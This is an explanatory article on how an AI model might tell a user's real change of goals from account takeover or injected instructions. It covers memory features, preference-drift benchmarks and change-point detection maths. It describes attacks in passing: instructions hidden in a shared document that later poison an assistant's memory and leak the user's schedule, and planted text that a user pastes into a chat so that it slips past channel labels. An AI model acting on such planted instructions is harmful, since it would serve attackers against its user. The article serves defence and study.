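# Telling a user's genuine sudden change of goals apart from account takeover and injected instructions

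## What an assistant sees when a user suddenly changes course

Many AI assistants now record facts, habits and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. Over months these records add up to a user profile, a stored picture of who the user is and what they tend to want. A profile is useful only while it fits the user, and people change. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in the pattern a model has learned, which makes its old predictions wrong. But a request that doesn't fit the profile may also come from a thief who has got into the account or a stranger who has planted an instruction in an email, so recognizing a real change in the user is partly a statistical problem and partly a security problem.

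In an invented example, Maria has used one assistant for fourteen months to plan a teaching career and save carefully for it. At 3 a.m., from a new phone in another country, she asks it to drop her course applications, cancel her subscriptions and send 4,000 euros to a payee she has never paid. She gives no reason, but her brother has died there. She flew out that day and bought a phone when she landed, and the undertaker wants the money before the funeral.

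This isn't strange to anyone who knows about the brother, but the assistant has no record of that background, and the same three requests could have reached it in several other ways.

### Seven causes of the same messages

1. The owner's circumstances have changed. This is the true story: a death, a journey, a bill.
2. The owner has changed her mind. Nobody has died. Maria has had doubts about teaching since the spring, and while staying with a friend abroad she decides to give it up. The 4,000 euros is a deposit on a flat.
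3. Someone has deceived or coerced the owner. A caller posing as a consular official has told Maria that her brother is in custody and needs bail by morning, or a man in the room is dictating what she types.
4. Another person is using the account with permission. Maria is in no state to deal with anything, so she has given her sister the password.
5. A thief is using the account. The thief wants the 4,000 euros, and refunds on course fees and subscriptions will help to cover it.
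6. An outsider wrote the text. Maria is on holiday and has asked the assistant to work through her inbox, where one email contains the three requests, phrased as if they were hers.
7. The assistant's own memory is wrong. Maria gave up the teaching plan in March, in a chat with memory switched off, and now lives abroad. Her requests are ordinary ones, and they look like a break only because the profile is out of date.

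A change of circumstances and a change of mind are both genuine changes because the account's owner now wants or needs something different, whether or not she announces it. The thief's case is account takeover, the use of a person's account or open session without any permission. Maria's sister had permission, so hers is not a takeover, although Maria may not have meant that permission to cover 4,000 euros. The email in the inbox is an injection, an instruction written by someone other than the user and hidden in material the assistant reads.

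An injected instruction can take effect long after the assistant reads it, so the cause of unusual activity may be something the assistant read days earlier. In memory poisoning, an injection puts a false fact or preference into the assistant's stored memory, where it later passes for the user's own. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example based on cases that outside security researchers reported to the company. A user opens a shared document whose formatting hides an instruction to the assistant. The assistant processes the document and does nothing. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instruction, the assistant writes the attacker's content into its memory, and the attacker begins to receive every update to the user's schedule.

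Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) describe the same difficulty on a smaller scale in *CAPTURE*. In their example, an assistant has a record that its user likes detailed technical explanations, and in the sixth week a sentence turns up asking for short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in one kind of meeting, or may be making a sarcastic remark after a long answer. The sentence may also come from the third paragraph of a file that somebody wrote to make the assistant careless. They point out that all four leave the same evidence within a single turn of conversation. Their list is shorter than Maria's because their attacker works only through documents, shared files and tool results, and does not impersonate the user at the keyboard. Their work therefore covers injection and memory poisoning but not account takeover.

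### What the assistant has to go on

The assistant's first source of evidence is the conversation, including the wording and order of the requests and the user's answers to any questions it asks. Maria's three requests are short and provide little information.

The assistant also has stored memory, but it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT does not retain every detail or search the whole history before each reply. It looks for context when that is likely to improve the response. An older version keeps an explicit list of remembered items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it leaves things out.

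According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics while the user is still chatting, so if she changes a deadline in one conversation, the new date is available in the next. Claude shares these topics with Cowork, which handles longer tasks, and information from Cowork tasks run in the cloud carries back into chat. Information can therefore enter the user's profile while Claude is working on a task, as well as when she is talking about herself.

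The gaps in memory matter for Maria. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. It never saves financial account numbers, even on request, so it cannot use memory to tell a familiar payee's account from a new one. It is also designed to save nothing from a chat in which it used the user's linked financial accounts. Both companies offer chats that leave no trace in memory. These rules are sensible for privacy, but they leave the profile with little information about illness and money. A diagnosis would explain a sudden change of plan very well, but on the default settings Claude will have no note of it.

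In both products, deleting a chat also does not delete the memories that came from it. An entry about Maria's teaching plans may therefore remain after the conversation that gave it context is gone.

The third kind of material is the channel label. In Hossain and colleagues' set-up, everything that reaches the assistant is a user's message, a retrieved document or a tool's result, and each item is labelled with the channel it came through. This record is called the item's provenance. Microsoft wants provenance to cover memory too, so that an assistant stores something only if it reflects what the user legitimately intended and carries clear information about its source. With good labels, an assistant could tell an instruction in Maria's inbox from one that Maria typed.

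However, a label records the channel a message came through, which can differ from who wrote it. Hossain and colleagues include attacks in which an outsider plants a claim in a document and the user later pastes the passage into the conversation. The passage then arrives on the user's own channel, although the attacker wrote it. Maria could do this innocently by copying a paragraph from an email and adding "please deal with this".

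Finally, there is device and login data. The company's login system can record the new phone, the foreign country and the hour, but the language model that writes the replies may receive none of it. Neither OpenAI's list of memory sources nor Anthropic's description of what Claude remembers includes devices or logins, though a developer can pass such data to the model another way. The details that make Maria's night look alarming may therefore never reach the model, leaving it with only three plain requests and a profile that they contradict.

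### What the assistant can now do

How much this matters depends on what the assistant can do with a request, and assistants' capabilities have grown quickly in 2026. In September OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and help with budgets, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user leaves, asking for approval before sensitive actions. Such an agent could withdraw a course application by email or through the college's website. It could probably also find the subscriptions, since OpenAI gives "What subscriptions am I paying for?" as a question that ChatGPT can answer from linked financial accounts.

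Companies are more cautious about money. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a payment service that OpenAI launched in November for its higher-paying US subscribers. The agent assembles a purchase, and the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. At the Canadian firm Wealthsimple, an assistant named Penny can prepare a transfer, including the contact and amount, but only the client can send it (BNN Bloomberg, *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades*, 2026). JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab went further, announcing within one week in October that outside agents may not move customers' money, although authorised connections may still read balances (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*,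 2026).

With products like these, a confirmation screen or the bank would probably stop Maria's 4,000-euro payment, but the withdrawal of her course applications might go through. Withdrawing an application is neither a purchase nor a transfer, so it is checked only if the developer has classed it as sensitive, and Maria may find it harder to undo than a payment. The payment checks may also change. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. An agent working within such limits would have to judge an unusual request without a fresh fingerprint from the user.

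### Two ways to be wrong

Computer-security researchers met this ambiguity long before there were assistants. In *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, Lane and Brodley (1998) built a program that learned a person's habits from the commands they typed into a Unix computer and flagged departures from those habits. They observed that an unfamiliar pattern might come from the valid user changing tasks or from an intruder. They distinguished two errors. A false alarm flags the owner's normal behaviour, which for an assistant means treating a genuine change as an attack. A missed attack, which they called a false acceptance, lets hostile behaviour through as normal. A stricter detector generally misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Lane and Brodley settled on 2 percent as an acceptable rate of false alarms and tried to miss as few attacks as they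 could at that rate.

Whether a 2 percent false alarm rate is low depends on the base rate, which is how common something is before considering evidence about a particular case. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that thieves are behind 100 of every million sessions, and that a detector catches all 100 but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It then flags almost 20,000 sessions in which the owner was at the keyboard, or about 200 for every thief. If that detector flagged Maria's session and nothing else were known, the odds would be about 200 to 1 that no thief was there.

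A new phone, a foreign country and an unknown payee on the same night shift those odds more than one odd command does. But the same base-rate arithmetic applies to every sign an assistant might use, and it applies at great scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Deaths, scams and stolen passwords each have their own base rate, so a single score for "unusual" cannot represent all of them.

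### Three questions

It helps to break the problem into three questions and to ask of each piece of evidence which of them it answers.

The channel the three requests came through helps show who made them. If they came from an email, Maria did not make them, even if they sound like her. If they came as user messages, they could be from Maria, someone else with access to her account, or a stranger whose words she pasted in.

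Login records, the device and a fingerprint check help show whether the account's owner is the person typing. A label identifying the channel a message came through doesn't help with this, even if it is always correct, because a thief with Maria's password types into the same box as Maria.

The evidence that settled the other two questions doesn't show whether the owner is acting freely. Maria's fingerprint works just as well when someone posing as a consular official is on the phone with her or a man is standing over her.

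| Cause | User's own channel? | Owner at the other end? | Owner acting freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed circumstances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed mind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner deceived or coerced | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another person with permission | Yes | No | Does not arise; the issue is what she allowed |
| Thief | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Text by an outsider | No, unless she pasted it in | Often | Perhaps, but the request is not hers |
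| Error in the assistant's memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the rows have the same answers. Maria is entitled to make these requests whether she is bereaved, no longer likes teaching, or gave it up months ago without the assistant recording it. The assistant can act on them without finding out which is true.

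## How often goals really change, and whether assistants keep up

If people hardly ever changed their goals, a sudden change in someone's requests would be suspicious in itself. There are few measurements of how often goals change, because conversation logs show what users asked for but seldom when or why their goals changed. One of the few direct attempts is a survey that Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) ran for *HorizonBench*, which tests whether AI assistants notice that a user's preferences have changed.

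### What changed for 160 people in 13 weeks

The 160 participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart, and gave a total of 83,024 ratings. In each survey they rated 52 everyday preferences, from food and daily routine to risk and style of work, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six of their own preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey they reported whether they had done it and rated the six preferences again.

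Li and colleagues thus had complete ratings from both dates for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which is the distance from the neutral midpoint to either end of the scale. By that rule, 17.5 percent of the events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9 percent). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

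The share depends heavily on the threshold. It rises to 69.6 percent if a one-point move is enough and falls to 6.6 percent if four points are required. So small shifts follow most new experiences, and large ones follow roughly one in six. The large ones matter more here because a one-point shift in how much somebody likes crowds wouldn't look like an account takeover.

About 82 of the 470 events met the three-point rule. Across 160 people and twelve weeks, that is roughly two large changes per person per year. The true rate could be higher, because this estimate leaves out unplanned events and events with incomplete ratings, or lower, because the method does not subtract how much the same ratings would have changed over a fortnight in which nothing happened.

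The study is of little help in understanding a night like Maria's, because a bereavement, a dismissal or an accident can't be scheduled two weeks ahead. The surveys did cover other significant life events, but the 17.5 percent does not include them. The counting rule would exclude even an event that changed all six ratings, as a brother's death might. The participants were also an unusual group. Nearly all were under 40, 80 percent were single, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. And they rated preferences, where a change is less drastic than abandoning a career.

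The study does support the modest expectation that an assistant serving someone for a year will see a few large shifts from ordinary causes alone. Bereavements, new jobs and house moves add to those. Even an event that is rare for any one person is common across a large service. If one user in a hundred lost a close relative in a given year (an invented figure), a service with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have about 33,000 newly bereaved users every day.

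Assistants can't rely on users to warn them in advance, either. Li and colleagues cite a finding from economics called projection bias, which is that people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Maria may have been sincere when she told her assistant in January that teaching was settled.

### Lasting changes and temporary ones

Some changes of goal are meant to last, while others end with the situation that caused them. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into *PersonaMem-v3*, a test of personal assistants with simulated users based on more than a million anonymised social-media actions. An interest in a hobby may persist for years, but one tied to a trip, purchase or medical consultation may expire within weeks.

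The procedure treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. An explicit action that supports a preference, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering over a post, counts for half. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest needs only three.

Rules like these suit a social-media feed, where a single click means little. They would fail Maria, because a death in the family produces one message at 3 a.m., not a pattern. But the distinction is still useful to her assistant. The payment to the undertaker is a single expense and no reason to stop treating her as a careful saver, but the withdrawn applications may mean that she no longer plans to teach.

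### When the user mentions the event but not the new preference

Li and colleagues tested assistants on simulated users because real conversations do not reveal what a user wants at each moment. They first fixed what each of 360 simulated users wanted over six months, then had language models write conversations to match. Each life event had a 15 percent chance of changing the user's preferences, a setting based on the human study, and a change affected two to five related preferences at once. The user then mentioned the event in conversation without stating the new preference, although later conversations sometimes expressed it.

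In one example, a restaurant owner goes through a break-up in September and asks for comforting stories. Over the autumn, her restaurant burns and she wins a heritage award. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model has to pick the best of five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong ones is another soothing story, which would have suited her in September.

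The test has 4,245 such questions, each with a history of about 163,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a 400-page book. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, which makes the test hard and explains how a model can score below the 20 percent expected from guessing. They tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2 percent, GPT-5 scored 13.5, and ten models scored below 20.

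When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time on average, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. All 25 models were above 25 percent. Every model was also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. The pattern is consistent but small, and models did badly even where nothing had changed, so relying on the old preference explains only part of the failure. In a version with shorter histories, which tested preferences within two weeks of their last mention, the outdated reply accounted for 47.7 percent of wrong answers.

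Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 percent. Removing every irrelevant conversation did not help, with scores of 27.0 and 58.0 percent. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference outright raised those scores to 49.0 and 69.0 percent, gains of 22 and 11 points. The models often failed to infer a new preference from the event that changed it, but could apply it once the user stated it.

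Part of the smaller gain, 11 points, may have nothing to do with what the sentence said. As a control, Li and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox. It did not improve GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points.

The inference isn't always obvious to people either. Three annotators read the user's old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose among five possible new preferences. A majority chose the intended answer on 86.7 percent of 60 questions. On the 42 questions where all three chose it, Gemini 4 Argon got 76.2 percent right from the full history and GPT-6 Astra got 33.3 percent. The best current models are approaching the accuracy of a careful reader, but leading models still differ widely.

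None of the memory tools that Li and colleagues tried helped, and most lowered accuracy. Assistants with long histories commonly search for relevant passages instead of rereading everything, but on questions about changed preferences, a keyword search cut Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 52.1 to 42.2 percent. The search retrieved the conversation about the life event for only 18.5 percent of questions, slightly less often than a random draw would have. Keyword search relies on shared words, and a conversation about a diagnosis has few in common with a later request for a pep talk. Mem0, which builds up memories as conversations arrive, did about as well as the full history, scoring 19.9 percent against 19.3 with GPT-4.1 answering. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read the relevant conversations, took notes with an instruction to record any changed preference, and then answered from the notes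 alone. They scored 21.5 and 42.0 percent, lower than when they read the conversations directly. A commercial assistant that answers from a summary of its user may lose the evidence of a change in the same way.

### When a new fact quietly cancels an old one

HorizonBench is mostly about preferences. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers facts and routines, as well as "implicit conflict", in which a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it.

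They divide these conflicts into two types. In a Type I conflict, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle, and months later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland, without ever saying that she has left Seattle. In a Type II conflict, a change in one fact undermines a different one. A user says he cycles to work every day, and later mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. He doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop recommending it for now.

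The test has 400 such conflicts, buried in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the models Chao and colleagues tested, 55.2 percent, and its results varied greatly by question type.

| Probe | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Type I | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution: does the model recognise that the old fact has lapsed? | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
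| Premise resistance: does it reject a question that assumes the old fact? | Since the user cycles daily, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Implicit policy adaptation: does it act on the new fact unprompted? | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

The gap between the first two rows matters most for a personal assistant. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified the old fact as outdated, but when a question assumed the old fact, it mostly answered as if it were still true. The other models Chao and colleagues tested were far weaker. These were GPT-5.4 (15.7 percent overall), two smaller OpenAI models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and four open models, of which Qwen3.5-27B did best at 31.3 percent. Five existing add-on memory systems, all running on the small GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1 and 17.8 percent.

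LightMem, the best of these memory systems, retrieved the new evidence for 67.8 percent of the open requests, such as the one about the week's commute, but 78.6 percent of its answers in those cases still failed. The problem began earlier, when the new evidence arrived. LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5 percent of cases but marked only 3.3 percent of those entries for updating, so both versions stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current. Chao and colleagues therefore built a prototype, CUPMem, which decides as new evidence arrives whether each related old memory still holds. Also running on GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0 percent overall, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 32 percent (Type I) and 43 percent (Type II) on the open requests.

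STALE also rewards some inferences that a careful assistant might prefer to check. In one Type II example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions a bark scorpion in a boot and relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could have been on a long holiday.

### Newer scores

Later systems have scored higher on STALE than CUPMem did, though the test setups differed. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, August 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 conflicts. The model's drafts, written from retrieved passages, scored 39.5 percent. They scored 73.6 percent after a second stage checked and repaired them.

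That second stage addresses a weakness in the usual way of checking a draft, which is to list its claims and compare each with the record. A list of weekend outings can depend on the user living in Seattle without naming the city. When Sun and He used GPT-5.5 to check claims this way, it caught the outdated assumption in only 38 percent of open-ended replies. Their system also lists what has changed about the user and tests whether the draft fits each new fact. A proposed change can trigger a repair only if the system finds one quotation for the old state and a later one for the new. A version that examined all three questions about a conflict together reached 87.9 percent, but Sun and He treat this as an upper bound, since a real assistant would not see the other two questions.

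The method has limits that matter for telling a change of goals from an attack. Its check on quotations covers their source and date, and it accepted all 290 test cases in which the newer statement did not really replace the older one. The system also did not improve accuracy on a harder set of 120 scenarios. Checking too eagerly can also make an assistant detect changes that did not happen. In an earlier version with a weaker model as checker, accuracy on ordinary questions about past conversations fell from 60.0 to 43.3 percent.

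In September, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported even higher scores, but only on Type II conflicts and in a different task, where an AI agent rejoins a team that changed its plans while the agent was away. Their method, *TRACE*, decides which memories the returning agent may still act on. It reached 88.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash but only 52 to 54 percent with a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. The 2026 results suggest that systems can now follow many unstated changes in a user's life if the developer pairs a strong model with a step that explicitly checks what has changed. They give little reason to assume that an ordinary assistant follows such changes.

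### Passing an update on to dependent memories

Type II conflicts are hard because memories depend on one another. If Maria gives up teaching, the note about her course applications is out of date. The savings target based on that note may be out of date too, along with the monthly budget based on the target. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to handle this in *PACMI*, which stores memories as a network with labelled links.

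PACMI gives each memory one of four states. An active memory can support a current answer. A memory marked "needs verification" depends on something that has changed. A historical-only memory is mainly for questions about the past, and a superseded memory holds a value that newer evidence has replaced. If an assistant has chosen a hotel for a trip and then learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the record of available rooms as superseded and follows the links from that record to other memories. The claim that the hotel suits the trip becomes "needs verification", and the decision to book it becomes historical-only. A memory with almost the same wording but no link to the hotel's availability stays active.

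PACMI keeps the text of every memory, which matters because people also ask about the past and an assistant may later find that an update was wrong. In Wang and colleagues' test, PACMI answered all the historical questions correctly, while a method that rewrote old memories in place answered 42 percent correctly.

Overall, PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, against 29 for the strongest alternative. Most of that advantage came from a step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Switching off the spread from memory to memory raised the errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each test case also had only six earlier memories, and Wang and colleagues supplied the links between them by hand. A real assistant would have to work out for itself that Maria's budget depends on her teaching plan. PACMI also assumes new evidence is true, so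 a planted claim would spread along the same links as a genuine one.

### What silence about the reason is worth

Maria gave no reason for her requests, which is evidence of a thief only to the extent that thieves are more likely than owners to give none. Suppose that 90 percent of thieves give no reason, and that 70 percent of owners with a genuine change of goals give none either (both figures are invented). Silence then multiplies the odds of a thief by 90/70, or about 1.3. If the odds were 200 to 1 against a thief beforehand, they would still be about 156 to 1 against. Silence would be strong evidence only if owners nearly always explained themselves.

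There is good reason to doubt that users explain their changes of goals. People don't usually justify themselves to software, and someone in the first hours of grief may not want to type out what happened. HorizonBench and STALE can't show how common unexplained changes are, because both include them by design. They do show that assistants handle such changes badly, so an assistant will often interpret an owner's unexplained change as a contradiction.

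A stated reason is not strong evidence of innocence either, since a thief can type "my brother has died" as easily as Maria can. It tells the assistant what the owner now wants only if the owner gave it. The single sentence that added 11 to 22 points in HorizonBench was always true and always came from the user. HorizonBench contains no attackers, which also limits what can be concluded from Hossain and colleagues' result on it. Their defence against memory poisoning scored 0.78 at revising beliefs, while a method that simply favours recent statements scored 0.79.

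## Detecting a break in a pattern, and why detection does not explain it

Noticing that somebody's behaviour has changed is an older and better understood problem than finding out why it changed. Engineers worked on a version of the first problem in the 1920s and 1930s, when manufacturers wanted to know as soon as a production line went wrong. Today one can calculate how much evidence a detector needs, how often it will raise a false alarm and how long it will take to react. The same calculations show when a detector is little use to an assistant like Maria's.

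### The shapes of drift

Researchers classify concept drift by how the new pattern arrives. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of a reader who suddenly becomes interested in meat prices in New Zealand when she is assigned to write about them. This is sudden drift, in which one pattern replaces another at a single moment. In gradual drift, both patterns are active for a while, and the new one becomes more frequent. Incremental drift passes through many small steps, so there is no clear boundary between old and new. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern comes back, as when a teacher's requests turn to lesson planning every September.

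The shape of a change is weak evidence of its cause. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists the COVID-19 pandemic, new market regulations and equipment failure as sources of sudden drift, and a bereavement or a stolen password would belong on the same list. Maria's slow loss of interest in teaching could look much like a series of small planted preferences.

Jiang and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with their social-media data. Users kept returning to 77 percent of the tracked preferences, and another 13 percent faded. Sharp bursts of interest were harder to interpret, because a burst could reflect a passing need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest.

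*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off deviations from its definition of drift, so by that definition Maria's single payment is an outlier rather than drift.

### Adding up small pieces of evidence

In the change-point problem, observations follow one probability distribution up to an unknown moment, the change point, and a different one afterwards. A detector should raise an alarm soon after the change point and seldom before it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the first methods to Walter Shewhart and E. S. Page. Shewhart's rule raises an alarm whenever a single observation falls outside set limits. It is simple, but it ignores earlier observations, so it can be very slow to catch small changes. Page's method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up evidence from successive observations.

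CUSUM needs two distributions. Let f(x) be the probability of an observation x under the normal pattern, and g(x) its probability under the pattern to be detected. The detector keeps a score S, which starts at zero and changes with each observation:

S(t+1) = max{S(t) + log(g(x)/f(x)), 0}

The logarithm is the natural one. An observation raises the score if it is more likely under g than under f, and lowers it if it is less likely. The score never falls below zero, so months of normal behaviour cannot build up a negative score that would delay the alarm after a thief takes over. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold b.

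Suppose (all the payment figures here are invented) that an account's owner pays a new payee on 2 percent of days and that a thief would do so on 40 percent. A day with a new payee then adds log(0.40/0.02), or 3.00, to the score. A day without one subtracts 0.49, because log(0.60/0.98) is −0.49. Set b at log 100, which is 4.61, and four days might look like this:

| Day | New payee? | Change in score | S |
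|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.49, held at zero | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | No | −0.49 | 2.51 |
| 4 | Yes | +3.00 | 5.50 (alarm) |

Starting from zero, this detector never triggers after a single day with a new payee, but it does trigger after a second such day if that day comes within three days of the first.

The threshold b limits false alarms. If there is no thief, the average time to an alarm is at least e^b observations, so a threshold of log 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 days. This guarantee is cautious, since the average for this owner, calculated from the possible sequences of days, is about 870 days.

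The delay depends on how fast the score climbs once a thief is active. Its average gain per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from g to f, a measure of how easily data from g can be told from data that follow f:

D(g||f) = Σ g(x) log(g(x)/f(x)), summed over the possible observations x

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the example it is 0.4 × 3.00 − 0.6 × 0.49, or about 0.90. The score has to rise by b at that rate, so the average delay is roughly b/D(g||f), which here is 4.61 divided by 0.90, or about 5 days. The approximation improves as b grows, and an exact calculation for this small example gives 5.6 days.

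Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a noisy signal whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

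The delay grows much more slowly than the average time between false alarms. To raise the guaranteed average time between false alarms from 100 days to 10,000, the owner's bank would have to double b, which would only double the delay, to about 10 days. When false alarms have to be very rare, no other method can do much better than CUSUM. If γ is the required average time between false alarms, the shortest achievable delay is about log γ divided by the divergence, and CUSUM attains it.

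### What a house move does to the delay

Suppose the owner has just moved house and pays a new payee (a plumber, a letting agent, a removal firm) on 25 percent of days. Nobody has stolen anything, but the old detector's score rises by an average of 0.38 a day and will reach the threshold in about 12 days.

*Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) explains when this happens. A "confusing change" is the paper's term for a harmless change that could set off the detector. An ordinary CUSUM score drifts upwards after a confusing change if the new pattern is closer, in divergence, to the bad pattern than to the old normal one. A rate of 25 percent is much closer to the thief's 40 percent than to the owner's former 2 percent.

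In this example, the detector can stop the false alarms both before and after the move by comparing the thief's pattern with the house-mover's pattern. But the divergence between those two patterns is only about 0.054, so detecting the thief would take about 85 days (4.61 divided by 0.054). By then the thief would have paid new payees on about 34 days.

A better algorithm would not make detection much faster. Chen and colleagues proved that if false alarms must be rare both before any change and after a harmless one, the detection delay cannot fall below about log γ divided by the smaller of the two divergences. They also built two detectors, S-CuSum and J-CuSum, for harder cases in which neither comparison works alone. Each keeps one score for whether anything has changed and another for whether the change is bad, and raises an alarm only when both are high. These detectors avoid the false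 alarms but are subject to the same minimum delay.

Under the formula, the delay is infinite if a genuine change and a theft produce exactly the same pattern in whatever the assistant records, because the divergence between them is then zero. If the assistant records only that a payment from Maria's account went to a new payee, it cannot tell the undertaker from a thief's accomplice, however long it watches.

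### When harmless and harmful changes can both happen

Chen and colleagues assume that only one change occurs, either harmless or bad. A real account can undergo both, in either order, since a thief may break in before or after the owner moves. Lau and Tay (2019) study this case in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*. They distinguish a critical change, which should raise an alarm, from a nuisance change, which should not. Their example is an electric motor, where a heavier load alters a bearing's vibration whether the bearing is healthy or damaged.

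Their model therefore needs four distributions. In the payment example, with a fourth invented figure for a thief who is active while the owner is also paying new people after a move, they are:

| | Owner has not moved | Owner has moved |
|---|---|---|
| No thief | f: new payee on 2% of days | f_n: 25% |
| Thief active | g: 40% | g_n: 55% |

Lau and Tay object to the obvious approach of running two detectors in sequence, because any mistake in the first stage carries over into the second. The first stage tests for both a house move and a thief. If it detects that the owner has moved, the second stage treats f_n as normal and tests for a change to g_n.

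In the payment example, suppose a thief breaks into the account and the owner has not moved. The thief's payments raise the "moved house" score by 0.85 a day, almost as fast as they raise the "thief" score, which grows by 0.90 a day. If the house-move alarm sounds first, stage two starts testing for g_n while the data still come from g, and its score rises by only about 0.009 a day. The system then treats the theft as a house move and is very slow to detect the thief. With slightly different figures the score would fall on average, and Lau and Tay note that the two-stage method can then fail completely.

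They compare whole explanations instead. For each possible starting day k, their method calculates

Λ(k,t) = max{∏g(x), ∏g_n(x)} / max over j of [∏f(x) before day j × ∏f_n(x) from day j]

where each product covers the observations from day k to today, t. The top line holds the better of two explanations with a thief, one in which the owner has moved and one in which she has not. The bottom line holds the best explanation without a thief, and it can place the house move on whichever day fits the data best, or leave it out. An alarm sounds when log Λ reaches b for any starting day in a window of recent observations. The window keeps the amount of computation manageable.

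Lau and Tay proved that the average time to a false alarm is at least ½e^b, no matter when the nuisance change happens. The worst average delay is at most about b/I, where I is the smallest of four divergences, one for each pairing of a pattern with a thief and a pattern without. In the example, the four are D(g||f) = 0.90, D(g||f_n) = 0.054, D(g_n||f) = 1.47 and D(g_n||f_n) = 0.20. I is therefore 0.054, which again gives a delay of about 85 days. The window also has to be longer than b/I, so the detector must keep about three months of payments.

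Their proof that no detector can do better in the long run requires that the thief's pattern g not resemble the harmless pattern f_n too closely. Specifically, D(g||f_n) must be larger than at least one of the other three divergences. In the house-move example it is the smallest of the four, so the proof does not cover it. The bound on the delay still holds, and Chen and colleagues' limit suggests that little improvement is possible.

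### How the method did in tests

In one set of simulations, Lau and Tay generated 4,096 signals of 65,536 readings each. The critical change was a shift in the average from 0 to 0.5, and the nuisance change was a rise in the variance from 1 to 2. When false alarms had to be rare, their method detected the critical change sooner on average than the two-stage method and two other alternatives. It also outperformed the two-stage method in simulations that did not meet the condition on g and f_n, by a large margin when the critical change came first. In another simulation, the detector had to estimate part of the post-change patterns from the data, which made it slower.

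They also used vibration recordings of motor bearings from Case Western Reserve University. A change in motor load from one to two horsepower was the nuisance change, and a fault 0.007 inches across was the critical one. Recordings of bearings run until they fail are hard to obtain, so Lau and Tay joined separate recordings of healthy and faulty bearings into 2,000 test sequences, half with the load change first and half with the fault first. Their method had the best results, but it was only 1 to 4 readings faster than the other methods, which is at most a third of a millisecond at 12,000 readings a second.

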